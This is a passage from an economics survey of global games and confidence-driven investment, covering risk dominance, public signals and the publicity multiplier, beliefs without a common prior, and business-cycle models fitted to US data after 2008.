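At the cutoff, a firm thinks the other's signal is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own. It therefore gives the other a 50 per cent chance of investing, and breaks even if its estimate of θ is 1/2. Away from the cutoff, this probability is different. With σ = 0.1, for example, a firm with a signal of 0.6 thinks the other will invest with a probability of 76 per cent. But at every signal, a firm can find its equilibrium choice by estimating θ, assuming the other has a 50 per cent chance of investing, and picking the better option.

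John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten had already named this choice *risk-dominant*. In a symmetric two-player game, it is the best choice for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action. At θ = 0.6, a firm with this belief expects to make 0.1 by investing, so investing is risk-dominant. At θ = 0.3, it expects to lose 0.2, so staying out is risk-dominant, even though the firms would each make 0.3 if both invested.

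Risk dominance therefore favours the choice that loses less if the firm has misjudged its partner, which need not be the one that pays best when both firms judge correctly. For any θ between 0 and 1/2, firms with precise signals forgo a joint gain. Strictly, this is no longer a coordination failure, because the game has no better equilibrium, but the loss is the same.

Howitt was bothered, as were Angeletos and Lian, that firms could fail to coordinate while predicting one another perfectly. The global game also removes this oddity. At θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, each firm invests 84 per cent of the time. Both invest 71 per cent of the time, and 27 per cent of the time one firm invests alone and loses money.

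With many firms, each firm's decision depends on the share of firms it expects to invest. Suppose investing pays θ − 1 + l, where l is that share. A firm whose signal is at the cutoff knows nothing about how its signal ranks among the others, so it regards every share from 0 to 1 as equally likely. On average it expects half the firms to invest, so its expected payoff is θ − 1/2, which is zero at a cutoff of θ = 1/2.

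When the game has a single equilibrium, the theory predicts how a change in payoffs affects investment. In the two-firm game, a subsidy of 0.1 to each investing firm lowers the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4. If signals are precise, the subsidy leads firms to invest when θ is between those values and changes little elsewhere. When both equilibria exist, the theory predicts only that the subsidy shifts the range of θ in which firms may or may not invest.

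A change can also have an unexpected effect, as when more collateral makes debt worth less. In a lending model by Morris and Shin, many lenders each decide whether to renew a loan to the same project. In a simple version, those who renew receive 1 if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails, those who withdraw collect collateral worth 0.3, and the project succeeds if the share that withdraws is smaller than θ. A lender at the cutoff thinks every share of withdrawals is equally likely, so it puts the chance of success at θ, and lenders renew if θ is above 0.3. If the collateral rises to 0.4, each lender is better protected, but the project now fails at any θ up to 0.4. Morris and Shin find that the second effect outweighs the first when collateral is low.

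Carlsson and van Damme proved the result for two-player games with two choices, including those in which the players' payoffs differ, and for any distribution of the errors. Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003) extended it to many players and many levels of investment. As the errors vanish, a single outcome remains as long as the actions are complements and extreme values of θ make the highest or lowest action best regardless of what the other players do. But which outcome remains can depend on the distribution of the errors, as in their example with two players and four actions. Similarly, Corsetti and co-authors found that the outcome of a currency attack with one large trader and many small ones depends on whether the large trader or the small ones have better information.

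The derivation depends on the extreme values of θ. If no possible θ made it worthwhile to invest alone, the chain of reasoning that starts from the highest values would never begin, and never investing would remain an equilibrium. A railway that cannot be profitable without factories, however well it is built, may be an example. The derivation also assumes that the firms agree on how the signals arise, which theories of confidence often do not assume.

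### News that everyone sees

So far, each firm has had only its private signal. Firms also read the same newspapers and official forecasts, and these public signals can move investment far more than their content justifies.

To see how, suppose a public signal y gives the average value of θ to expect before private signals arrive, and θ is normally distributed around it with standard deviation τ. A smaller τ means better public information. Each firm combines what it has into an estimate of θ,

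(σ² × y + τ² × x) / (σ² + τ²).

With σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, the public signal has a weight of 0.2 and the private signal has a weight of 0.8. If y is 0.5, firms still invest when their estimate is above 0.5.

If y falls to 0.4, a firm needs a private signal of 0.525 to keep its estimate at 0.5, so the direct effect of the news is small. But this firm knows that the other has also seen the 0.4. It expects the other's private signal to be about 0.5, which would give the other an estimate of only 0.48. The firm therefore puts the chance that the other's estimate is above 0.5 at just 43 per cent. It needs 50 per cent to invest, so it stays out. That makes firms with slightly better estimates more pessimistic about their partners, and the cutoff keeps rising until it reaches 0.73.

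| Public signal y | Estimate of θ a firm needs to invest | Private signal that gives this estimate | Private signal needed if only the news about θ mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.525 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.475 |

A fall of 0.1 in the public signal raises the private signal a firm needs by about 0.31, more than twelve times the 0.025 that the public signal's information about θ would justify. Morris and Shin call the corresponding ratio for very small changes the *publicity multiplier*, which is about 15 here when y is near 0.5. This is the main formal account of how a shared view of the economy can drive investment. Even if a firm learns almost nothing new about its own project from a gloomy forecast, it learns that every other firm has read the same forecast.

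If the public signal is precise enough, several equilibria return. Morris and Shin give the exact condition. Let

γ = (σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²).

The cutoff k for a firm's estimate of θ then solves

k = Φ(√γ × (k − y)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The right-hand side is the chance, in the eyes of a firm at the cutoff, that the other stays out. If γ is at most 2π, about 6.28, there is one solution for every y. If γ is larger, there are several for some values of y.

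At σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, γ is about 3.5, so there is one equilibrium. If τ falls to 0.15, γ rises to about 11.7, and with y = 0.5 the equation has solutions at 0.07, 0.5 and 0.93. Firms may then invest whenever their estimate is above 0.07, or only when it is above 0.93, and either pattern is self-fulfilling. There are multiple equilibria only while y is between about 0.45 and 0.55. At y = 0.6 there is again a single equilibrium, in which firms invest at any estimate above about 0.02. So when public information is precise, the outcome is open if the news is near the middle, but clearly good or bad news determines it almost regardless of what individual firms have seen.

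When private signals are much more precise than public ones, the condition for a single equilibrium is approximately σ ≤ 3.5τ². So if the error in the public signal shrinks tenfold, the largest private error that still guarantees one equilibrium shrinks a hundredfold. The public signal y can affect investment even when firms give it almost no weight in estimating θ. For example, if σ equals τ² and both become tiny, the cutoff with y = 1/3 stays at about 0.565 instead of 1/2.

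Morris and Shin cite indirect evidence from advertising. Michael Chwe observed in 1998 that advertisers pay an exceptionally high price per viewer during the Super Bowl, when viewers know that a huge audience is watching with them. He guessed in advance which products people want partly because others have them, such as Macintosh computers or beer, and which they want regardless, such as batteries. Sellers of the first group did pay the premium for large audiences. This fits the theory, though these products may differ from batteries in other ways that make a large audience valuable. On investment itself, Morris and Shin only suggest that a well-publicised project in a run-down neighbourhood may do more to attract other investors than its size implies, which could help explain why cities subsidise stadiums.

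### Prices as public signals

The most important objection to the single equilibrium is that Morris and Shin's condition treats the precision of public information as given. Investors watch share prices, bond yields and exchange rates, which reflect what other investors privately know. In *Crises and Prices*, Angeletos and Werning (2006) added a financial market to a coordination game. People with private information about θ trade an asset, and its price becomes a noisy public signal of θ.

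Suppose, in the formula above, that the error in the price is always twice the error in a private signal. At σ = 0.1, the price has an error of 0.2 and γ is 3.5. Halving σ also halves the error in the price, and γ rises to 13.9, well above the limit of 6.28. If the public signal had kept its error of 0.2, γ would have fallen to 0.8. With a price, better private information therefore brings back several equilibria, whereas it removes them when the public signal's error is fixed. Angeletos and Werning found that small private errors guarantee several equilibria in their model, and that the price may take several values too. Even when there is one equilibrium, less noise can make it more sensitive to shocks unrelated to fundamentals. They get similar results when people observe one another's actions instead of a price.

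Hellwig, Mukherji and Tsyvinski (2006), in *Self-Fulfilling Currency Crises*, reached a related conclusion for currency attacks, where everyone observes the interest rate. Their model has several equilibria if the supply of domestic assets responds strongly enough to the interest rate and shocks to the supply of bonds are small. They conclude that this multiplicity does not arise only from assuming common knowledge.

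There are three replies to this objection, and none fully answers it. One is that a price does more than convey information. In Tarashev's (2003) *Currency Crises and the Informational Role of Interest Rates*, the interest rate is a public signal but also changes how traders' decisions affect one another. Traders can therefore know the fundamentals almost perfectly and still be unsure what the others will do, and Tarashev finds a single equilibrium even where Morris and Shin's condition on precision fails. Models of this kind can evidently have one equilibrium or several, depending on how the market works.

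Another reply questions whether the comparison of precisions means much. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, accept that prices can restore several equilibria, but point out that nobody knows what the models' noisy signals correspond to in real life. With Muhamet Yildiz, they later published the theory in terms of what players believe about one another. This is possible because the chains in the derivation above require only that a firm at any signal between 0 and 1 thinks the other equally likely to be more or less optimistic, and that both firms know this. These beliefs need not come from measurement error. Applied work then has to establish whether a firm that is less optimistic than the consensus thinks the other firm is probably more optimistic than it is. If it does, the shared view is strong enough to support more than one outcome.

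Angeletos and Lian offer a third view, which seems the most useful for what follows. They argue that self-fulfilling beliefs can matter even in a game with one equilibrium, because small shocks can cause large swings purely by changing what people expect of one another. In the case with τ = 0.2, for example, a firm with a private signal of 0.6 invests if the public signal is 0.5 but stays out if it is 0.4, although its estimate of θ falls only from 0.58 to 0.56.

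### Similar information and visible preparations

A public signal is an extreme case of people having similar information. Basak, Deb and Kuvalekar (2026), in *Similarity of Information in Games*, show that whether a smaller increase in similarity has a milder version of the same effect depends on how similarity is defined. Their example is a bank run with the payoffs of the two-firm game, where leaving money in the bank corresponds to investing. Each depositor sees a low, middle or high signal. Those with low signals always run and those with high signals always stay. In the worst equilibrium, those with middle signals run too.

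More correlated signals can rule that equilibrium out. Correlation rises if high signals are paired less often with low ones and more often with middle ones. A depositor with a middle signal then thinks the other is more likely to have a high signal and stay, so running becomes less attractive. Behaviour depends on what each person infers about others from their own signal. Basak and colleagues therefore call information more similar if each person, whatever signal they have seen, thinks it more likely that another person saw the same signal and less likely that the other saw any different one. Greater similarity enlarges the set of symmetric equilibria, in which everyone follows the same rule, for a broad class of games in which each player cares about their own signal's value. A weaker version, which also counts signals that are close but not identical, has much the same effect when everyone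 cares about a common θ.

The paper's motivation is the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, which observers linked to depositors reading the same posts on Twitter, and more generally algorithms that show like-minded people the same content. The result is that such content makes both the best and the worst outcomes easier to sustain, so whether it helps or harms depends on which outcome people expect. This doesn't imply that the content causes runs or slumps.

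Firms might also tell one another what they know. Baliga and Morris, in work that Morris and Shin summarise, found that this helps in the two-firm game if a firm that stays out gains nothing from the other's investment. Both firms can then report their signals honestly and invest whenever their pooled estimate of θ makes joint investment worthwhile. But if a firm that stays out gains even slightly from the other's investment, for example through extra passers-by, it wants the other to invest even when it has no intention of doing so itself. Each firm then has a reason to exaggerate, so their reports become unreliable.

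Preparations may be more informative than talk. In *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle 2026), two players each prepare an ambitious or a safe action, see a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then either go ahead or cancel their plans and start again after a delay. Suppose each earns 5 if both are ambitious and 3 if both play safe. If they differ, the ambitious player earns 1 and the safe one 4. Against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, the ambitious action earns 3 on average and the safe one 3.5, so the safe action is risk-dominant and the standard global game would select it.

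Kuhle reaches the opposite conclusion when scouting is precise, delay reduces payoffs only slightly and players occasionally make mistakes. Suppose the other player intends to play safe but, one time in twenty, prepares the ambitious action by mistake and goes through with it. Playing safe is worth about 3.05. A player can instead keep preparing the ambitious action, call off every round in which the two plans don't match, and get 5 after about twenty rounds on average. With nearly perfect scouting, this is better than playing safe if each round of delay reduces the payoff by less than about 3.4 per cent. Playing safe is therefore unstable, and the probability that play ends in the ambitious outcome approaches 1.

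The result depends on each player's power to veto the other's plan. If a player can force both plans through at no cost, all the original equilibria return. Companies negotiating a joint venture have this veto, because neither is bound until both have signed. Independent investors usually lack it. A firm that sees its neighbour preparing to stay out can cancel its own project, but it can't make the neighbour plan again.

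## Confidence as a belief about other people's optimism

If private signals are precise and there is no public news, the two firms in a global game invest when θ is above 1/2 and stay out when it is below. Confidence then has no effect on investment, so two countries with θ at 0.4 both get none, whatever the mood in each. Angeletos and Lian see the same threat to the older theories, which treated animal spirits as jumps between equilibria and so need more than one equilibrium.

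In the last section, a gloomy public forecast lowered the probability a firm assigned to the other firm being more optimistic than itself, which showed where confidence might re-enter the analysis. Izmalkov and Yildiz ask what happens if this probability differs from one half without any forecast.

### The measure q

Each firm again sees θ plus a small error. Economists normally assume a *common prior*, meaning that people's beliefs differ only because their information differs. Izmalkov and Yildiz drop this assumption. Each firm thinks its own signal is right on average but may hold any view about the other firm's errors. The two firms' views mirror each other, and both firms know this.

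Let q be the probability a firm assigns to the other firm having the higher signal. With a common prior, both firms agree on the chance that firm 1 has the higher signal and on the chance that firm 2 does. These chances are equal by symmetry and add up to 1, so q must be 1/2. Without a common prior, both firms can have a q of 0.7, although at most one of them can be the more optimistic.

Suppose both firms invest when their signal is above some cutoff k. A firm whose signal is exactly k thinks the other invests with probability q, so it expects to make

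k − (1 − q)

by investing. This is zero at k = 1 − q. A firm therefore invests when its signal plus q exceeds 1. The elimination argument from the global game still works, but its two bounds now close in on 1 − q instead of 1/2, so no other behaviour survives.

Suppose θ is 0.4 and signals are so precise that both firms see almost exactly 0.4. If q is 0.5, θ + q is 0.9, which is below 1, so neither firm invests. If q is 0.7, θ + q is 1.1, so both invest and each makes 0.4. A rise of 0.1 in q has the same effect on the decision to invest as a rise of 0.1 in θ. For any θ between 0 and 1, the only possible outcome is that both firms invest if q is high enough and that neither does if q is low enough.

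Firms with a q of 0.7 misjudge each other's signals, but this does not lower their payoffs because they still predict each other's actions correctly. When signals are precise, no q is too high. As q approaches 1, firms invest whenever θ is above 0, which is exactly when joint investment is profitable.

### Why a tiny error is enough

If a firm deciding alone could measure θ almost perfectly, its optimism would hardly matter, because its estimate could not be far off. But in the two-firm game, q depends on how one firm's error compares with the other's, regardless of how large the errors are.

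Suppose each firm believes that the other overestimates θ by 0.01 on average, and that both firms' errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ.

| Standard deviation σ of the errors | q | Signal needed to invest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.005 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

An expected bias of 0.01 hardly matters if typical errors are ten times as large, but if they are half as large as the bias, the other firm almost always looks more optimistic. The better the firms' information, the more a given suspicion about the other firm changes what they do. Learning does not necessarily remove this effect, because q stays the same if experience reduces both the suspected bias and the errors tenfold.

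Neither firm has to think the other is biased on average. Suppose each thinks that the other overestimates θ by 0.003 with probability 0.7 and underestimates it by 0.007 with probability 0.3, and that its own error is always below 0.001. Each then expects the other's error to average zero, but q is 0.7, and at θ = 0.4 both invest. If each instead thinks the other underestimates θ by 0.003 with probability 0.7 and overestimates it by 0.007 with probability 0.3, q is 0.3 and both stay out.

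With many firms, each firm's decision depends on the probability it assigns to enough others being more optimistic. Suppose a project costs 0.5, pays 1 if it succeeds, and succeeds if at least a share 1 − θ of firms invest. At θ = 0.4, it needs 60 per cent of them. With a common prior, a firm at the cutoff thinks every share is equally likely, so it sees a 40 per cent chance that at least 60 per cent of firms are more optimistic than itself. Its expected payoff of 0.4 is less than the cost, so it does not invest. If each firm instead believes that the others' signals are too high by half a standard deviation, the chance rises to about 60 per cent and the firms invest. The cutoff value of θ falls from 0.5 to about 0.31.

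The right measure of confidence depends on the game. Izmalkov and Yildiz point out that q suits games in which firms decide only whether to invest. When firms choose how much to invest and respond smoothly to one another, the relevant measure is how much higher a firm expects the other's estimate to be than its own. As errors in the estimates shrink, so does this expected gap, and its effect usually fades.

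### Slight optimism that adds up

The effect need not fade if firms care enough about matching one another. Suppose a firm invests a weighted average of its own estimate of θ, with weight 1 − ρ, and the amount it expects the other firm to invest, with weight ρ. Here ρ is the reaction slope. If each firm thinks the other's estimate is higher than its own by b, then a firm with estimate x invests

x + b × ρ / (1 − ρ).

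When b is 0.01, the extra investment is 0.015 at ρ = 0.6, 0.09 at ρ = 0.9 and 0.99 at ρ = 0.99. It builds up as in the multiplier. Each firm adds a little because it expects the other to be more optimistic, a little more because it expects the other to think the same of it, and so on.

*Expectations, Networks, and Conventions* (Golub and Morris, 2020) studies many players who each care more about some of the others than the rest, in the limit as ρ approaches 1. In this limit everyone invests practically the same amount, whatever signal they have seen. If they cared only about matching one another, any common amount would be an equilibrium, but a very small weight on θ selects one.

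If all firms except the most optimistic think that the firms they deal with expect, on average, even slightly more than they do, the common amount is the highest estimate that any signal could give anyone. Firms can end up at this amount even when none of them holds that estimate, because they act on a chain of beliefs about others' beliefs.

It would be odd if even the most optimistic firms thought nobody could be gloomier than they are, so Golub and Morris also allow for some pessimism at the top. Suppose θ cannot be negative, and every firm with an estimate below 0.9 thinks its partners' estimates are on average at least 0.02 higher than its own. Firms at 0.9 or above may think their partners' estimates are lower, but by no more than 0.001 on average. The common amount is then at least

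0.9 / (1 + 0.001/0.02) ≈ 0.86.

If the most optimistic firms expect a shortfall of up to 0.02, as large as the others' optimism, the guarantee drops to 0.45. General optimism can therefore have much less effect if the most optimistic firms doubt that others share their optimism.

None of this can happen with a common prior. Golub and Morris show that the common amount then equals the average estimate people held before they saw any signals. If some firms think their partners are more optimistic than they are, others must think the opposite, and the two cancel out over the whole chain.

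The argument is strongest when people care about little besides matching others. Golub and Morris give the example of traders who buy an asset mainly to resell it. A factory's returns depend a good deal on its own costs and products, so a slope of 0.99 is hard to believe. At a slope of 0.6, slight optimism about others has only a slight effect.

### Optimism on both sides of a trade

Confidence can also matter when everyone has a common prior. Angeletos and La'O (2013), in *Sentiments*, imagine an economy of islands that each make one good. Each island decides how much to produce before it meets a randomly drawn trading partner. If the partner has produced a lot, the island's own good sells at a higher price, so an island produces more when it expects its partner to produce more. The reaction slope is below 1, and there is only one equilibrium.

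If the two islands could talk before producing, one could be optimistic only if the other were pessimistic, because a better price for one is a worse price for the other. Output would then depend on productivity alone. But if they cannot talk, both may expect a good price. Angeletos and La'O prove that output can move without any change in fundamentals exactly when communication is imperfect in this sense.

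In their main example, each island receives a noisy signal of its partner's productivity and a noisy signal of what its partner has heard about it. The errors in the second signal have a part that is common to all islands. When this common part is positive, every island thinks its partner has probably heard good news about it and will produce more. Every island therefore produces more too, even though none has changed its beliefs about anyone's productivity.

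Suppose the reaction slope is 0.5 and all the errors vary as much as productivity does between islands. In the model, the common error then raises output about 3 per cent as much as an equally large and publicly known rise in everyone's productivity would. At a slope of 0.9 the figure is about 5 per cent. These fractions are small, but individual firms differ from one another much more than a whole economy fluctuates, so the common error could also be large.

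Angeletos and La'O pair the islands to remove a limit on how much investment can vary. In the usual models, firms respond to the average action and to a fundamental that is the same for everyone. If responses are linear and there is a common prior, investment cannot vary more than it would if everyone knew the fundamental, because a rational forecast never varies more than the thing it forecasts. This limit no longer applies when each firm is concerned with one particular partner's action instead of the average.

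A variant of the model produces a boom and a bust. At first, only a minority of islands have the misleading signals. These islands pass the signals on when they trade, so optimism spreads and output rises. But when two optimistic islands from different regions meet, they compare what they know and discover the truth. Such meetings eventually end the optimism, and output falls.

Angeletos and La'O also add capital and compare the model with US data. They set the size of the confidence shock so that output varies as much as it does in the data, so only the other variables can be used to test the model. Employment and consumption vary about as much as in the data. Investment varies 2.5 times as much as output, against 3.3 times in the data, and labour productivity varies only about a third as much as in the data. Angeletos and La'O drop the common prior in this version because they could not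 solve it otherwise. People on each island now believe that all the other islands' signals are biased by the same amount, and changes in that supposed bias drive the economy.

### Firms that cannot tell why they are selling

In *Sentiments and Aggregate Demand Fluctuations*, Benhabib, Wang and Wen (2014) keep the common prior but drop complementarity in payoffs. In their model, households decide what to buy based on the income they expect, and firms must produce before they see their sales. A firm wants to make more if its own product has become popular, but slightly less if demand has risen everywhere, because real wages rise too. If firms knew which of the two had happened, output would be constant.

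But each firm sees only one signal, which mixes the popularity of its product with households' general optimism. Suppose popularity has a weight of 1/4 in the signal and a variance of 1, optimism has a weight of 3/4 and a variance of 1/9, and the elasticity of substitution between products is 2. A firm's best response is then to raise output by 4/3 of its signal. If households expect income to be 1 per cent above normal, signals rise by 0.75 on average and output rises by 1 per cent, which fulfils the households' expectation even though nothing else has changed.

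Optimism is self-fulfilling only at one variance. If its variance were 1/4, firms would more often attribute a strong signal to general demand and hold back, so an expected 1 per cent rise in output would produce a rise of only 0.23 per cent. If optimism hardly varied, firms would attribute nearly every strong signal to the popularity of their own products, and output would rise by almost 3 per cent. The size of swings in optimism therefore depends on how uncertain firms are about their own products, which is an unusually definite prediction for a theory of this kind. Constant output is also an equilibrium.

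Whether the swings occur depends on what firms can find out. Benhabib and colleagues show that they vanish if firms can ask customers how much they would buy at a stated price, because the answers contain exactly the mixture of popularity and general demand that a firm needs. The swings return if customers are unsure of their own tastes when asked, or if firms learn the quantity they will sell but not the price. In the latter case there is a range of equilibria, so the theory gives an upper limit on the variance of optimism rather than a single value. With an elasticity of 2, that variance can be anything from 0 to 1/8 of the variance of popularity.

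### The dispute over the common prior

The common prior rules out confidence in the sense of q, and many economists would count that in its favour. If q can take any value, a θ of 0.4 is compatible with either investment or no investment, just as it was when the game had two equilibria. Heller and Winter (2020), in *Biased-Belief Equilibrium*, find a similar problem in two-player games where people may hold distorted beliefs about what their opponent is doing, provided that the distortion serves them well. Unless the allowed distortions are restricted, a very large set of outcomes can persist in many games.

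Izmalkov and Yildiz argue that q can be measured by asking a firm how likely it is that the other firm has a more optimistic outlook than its own. Given the answer, the theory makes a definite prediction. For example, a firm with a precise signal of 0.4 that answers 50 per cent and then invests would contradict the theory. They add that people show systematic biases, and that cutoffs in laboratory global games tend to be lower than the common prior implies, which is consistent with q above 1/2.

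The argument doesn't need to assume equilibrium, because the cutoff 1 − q follows from eliminating choices that could never be worthwhile. The same is true of Golub and Morris's game for any ρ below 1. This answers the objection that equilibrium assumes people predict each other's strategies correctly, which seems inconsistent if they disagree about everything else.

This is a good defence of q as something to measure, but Izmalkov and Yildiz take beliefs as given, so they do not explain why q should be high in one country and low in another. Heller and Winter offer one possible explanation for the case of complementary investments. A player who visibly expects a partner to invest a lot will also invest a lot, which encourages the partner to do the same. Wishful thinking can therefore benefit the player who holds it, and so persist. With suitable restrictions on beliefs, they find that both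 players invest more than in the worst ordinary equilibrium. The explanation requires partners to see each other's optimism and believe it will last, which is easier for two firms in a long relationship than for thousands of strangers.

Data on output cannot settle the dispute. Angeletos and La'O prove that their rational islands produce the same movements in output and average forecasts as islands whose forecasts shift for no reason. To tell them apart, economists would have to ask people what they think others believe, and the wording of the question would matter. At θ = 0.4 and q = 0.7, a firm with a precise signal is almost certain that the other will invest, because the other's signal is almost certainly above the cutoff of 0.3. A survey that asked how likely other firms are to invest would get an answer near 100 per cent, even though the belief that produced the investment was a 70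 per cent chance that the other firm is more optimistic.

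## Models of whole economies fitted to data

Data on output can help show whether complementarity between firms, or swings in their confidence, could be large enough to matter for a whole economy, though they cannot settle the dispute over the common prior. Economists build a model that contains the mechanism, choose its parameters to reproduce some facts, and test it against other facts. Angeletos and La'O did this on a small scale with their island model.

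A good fit shows that the mechanism can produce movements of the right size with believable parameters, but not that it caused the movements in the data, because a different model may fit equally well. The usual benchmark is the *real business cycle model*, in which rational households and firms share the same information and respond to changes in productivity.

### A slump that outlasts its cause

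After the recession of 2007–2009, output per head in the United States resumed growing at roughly its old pace, but by 2023 it still had not returned to its old path. In a real business cycle model, temporary shocks have temporary effects, so the economy should have caught up. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel built a model to explain why it didn't.

As in Chamley's simple version, the complementarity comes from demand, and firms can pay a fixed cost to use a better technology. In this model they make that choice every quarter. The technology may represent new equipment, an extra shift or a reopened plant. Each firm knows last quarter's productivity and sees a private signal of this quarter's, so the firms play a global game. If the signals are precise enough, only one equilibrium remains.

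When capital is plentiful, it is cheap to rent, and more firms upgrade. Output rises, households save more, and there is more capital the next quarter. When productivity is in a middle range, the economy can therefore settle at either a high or a low level of capital and output, depending on its history, even though each quarter's game has only one equilibrium.

Four parameters matter most for the coordination problem.

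| Parameter | Value | Fact used to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between products | 2.92 | Listed US firms charged on average 52 per cent above marginal cost |
| Productivity gain from upgrading | 1.7 per cent | Firms' productivity fell by that much, relative to trend, after 2007 |
| Cost of upgrading, if all firms pay it | 1.1 per cent of output | Forecasters saw a 0.63 per cent chance, on average, of output shrinking by more than 2 per cent |
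| Typical error in a private signal of productivity | 0.09 per cent | The middle half of forecasts of current output spans 0.24 per cent |

The last two facts come from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey of economists who predict the US economy. Using it this way assumes that firms disagree about the present as much as forecasters do. The resulting signals are precise enough to guarantee a single equilibrium, but only by a modest margin. By the paper's formulas, a single equilibrium would no longer be guaranteed if the middle half of forecasts spanned more than about 0.34 per cent. Estimates by managers who don't follow the national accounts for a living may well be spread more widely than that.

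The margin is even smaller for the elasticity. At the values Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel use for capital's share and labour supply, their condition for several equilibria without private signals requires an elasticity below 3, which means prices more than 50 per cent above marginal cost. The measured markup is 52 per cent. One of the other estimates they cite is an elasticity of 3.79, at which the condition fails.

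In simulations that illustrate the model's behavior, the economy starts in the high state and productivity is reduced for two or three quarters. Productivity then recovers at its usual pace, closing half the gap in just under three years.

| Shock | Productivity at its lowest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard deviations a quarter, for two quarters | about 1.2 per cent below normal | Firms keep the better technology and the economy recovers as in a real business cycle model |
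| Two standard deviations a quarter, for three quarters | about 1.7 per cent below normal | Many firms drop the better technology and recovery takes much longer |
| Three standard deviations a quarter, for three quarters | about 2.6 per cent below normal | The economy settles in the low state and stays there after productivity has recovered |

For 2007–2009, Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel chose productivity shocks that made the model's measured productivity match the data during the recession, and then let underlying productivity recover. The shocks were large enough to push the model economy into the low state. In the data, output, consumption and employment settled about 10 per cent below their old trends, and the model roughly reproduces this. The model fits investment less well, which fell by about 45 per cent and stabilised at 25 per cent below trend in the data, against 32 and 15 per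 cent in the model. They point out that much of the actual fall was in house building, which they do not model.

The model's fit to the data is a weaker test than it looks, because the productivity gap between its two states was set from the fall in productivity after 2007, on the assumption that the country had moved from one state to the other. By the model's own equations, a permanent 1.7 per cent fall in productivity would lower long-run output by about 8 per cent even without a coordination problem, so a lasting productivity slowdown with some unrelated cause would fit the same lower path. The coordination story adds an explanation of why productivity stayed low, and data on overhead costs support it. If firms had given up a costly technology, these costs should have fallen too, and their share of sales fell by about 1.25 percentage points after 2007, close to the 1.1 per cent of output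 in the model.

The model also explains why deep slumps are more common than equally large booms. Skewness, a standard measure of this asymmetry, is zero for output in the real business cycle model and −0.46 in this model. In US data, it is −1.24 for 1985–2015 and −0.47 for 1967–2015. But complementarity hardly helps explain the size of swings in investment. Investment varies 3.1 times as much as output in the data, 1.4 times as much in this model and 1.3 times as much in the real business cycle model.

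In this model, pessimism about other firms keeps the economy in the low state, but productivity and the capital stock fully determine that pessimism, so confidence has no independent role. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel say that their model rules out swings driven by animal spirits. The model also does not explain what started the recession. Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel used productivity shocks for simplicity and argue that a financial shock that destroyed capital could have pushed the economy into the same trap.

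### Collapses of consumer confidence

*Confidence Collapse in a Multi-Household, Self-Reflexive DSGE Model* (Morelli, Benzaquen, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2019) puts confidence at the centre of its account of the same episode. In the model, confidence is a household's willingness to spend, which falls after the household sees that others have spent less. Confidence can therefore collapse without anyone forecasting what others will do.

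Their model comes down to one S-shaped curve linking this quarter's consumption to last quarter's, much like the curve g(e) in the earlier worked example. Suppose that, with normal productivity, consumption is

0.4 + 0.6 / (1 + e^(10(c₀ − c))),

where c is last quarter's consumption and c₀ is the level around which households switch between caution and confidence. If c₀ is 0.74, consumption can stay at about 0.89 or at about 0.42, and the tipping point between them is 0.85. After a one-off fall of 4 per cent from the high level, consumption recovers. After a fall of 6 per cent it keeps sliding, slowly at first, until it has halved. If c₀ were 0.70, the economy could survive a fall of about 27 per cent. At 0.75, the high level would not exist.

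Morelli and colleagues get four patterns by varying c₀ and the steepness of the curve: steady high output, high output with short recessions, long booms alternating with long slumps, and low output with brief spikes. They think 2008 may have been a jump from the high level to the low one. They also suggest that central banks could prevent such jumps with reassuring narratives, which would lower c₀ in the model.

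The expected wait for a collapse grows exponentially with the ratio of the height of the barrier between the two states to the size of the shocks. Morelli and colleagues conclude that the probability of a crisis is practically unknowable and that markets cannot price the risk. In their example, with a ratio of 25, an error of 10 per cent in the height of the barrier changes the frequency of crises about twelvefold. But a ratio of 25 implies a wait of the order of e²⁵, or 70 billion, periods. For a crisis every 50 years or so, the ratio would be nearer 5, and the same error would change the frequency by a factor of less than two. Their conclusion therefore holds for extremely rare disasters but is much weaker for slumps as frequent as those countries have had.

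The 2019 model has no capital. Morelli, Naumann-Woleske and colleagues (2021), in *Economic Crises in a Model with Capital Scarcity and Self-Reflexive Confidence*, add it and let low confidence reduce investment as well as spending. Slumps can then last orders of magnitude longer, because by the time households regain confidence there is too little capital to produce much. Capital also prolongs slumps in Schaal and Taschereau-Dumouchel's model, which derives the S-shape from the behavior of profit-seeking firms, whereas the Bouchaud group assumes it. The group simulated its 2019 and 2021 models without fitting them to data, so they show only that such a feedback could produce a collapse. The 2021 paper plots US consumer confidence, consumption and investment, which all fell sharply after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008. Confidence took six years to recover. This pattern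 is consistent with a self-fulfilling collapse of confidence, but also with households responding to a real financial crisis.

### Can government spending make firms more confident?

If an economy stays in a slump because firms are pessimistic about one another, a government might end it by giving them a reason to expect more. John Cochrane, an economist critical of the 2009 stimulus, complained that people recommended spending to raise confidence without theory or evidence that it would work. Guimaraes, Machado and Ribeiro (2014) provided a theory in *A model of the confidence channel of fiscal policy*.

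In their model, a firm must pay a fixed cost before it can invest, and each firm sees productivity with a small private error. Households treat what the government provides, such as parks, as one more variety of goods. More parks make them value other goods more, so demand for private products rises. Firms therefore invest at lower productivity than before, partly because demand for their own products is higher and partly because each firm knows that the others face higher demand too.

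In the two-firm game, nearly three-quarters of a subsidy's effect comes from each firm expecting the other to respond. A subsidy of 0.1 to each investing firm lowered the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4. If signals have an error of 0.1 and a firm thought its partner would ignore the subsidy and keep the old cutoff, it would lower its own only to about 0.47. These expectations also explain why a government would publicize its plans. Guimaraes and colleagues note that if spending worked mainly because prices are slow to change, as in many standard models, announcing it early would only weaken its effect.

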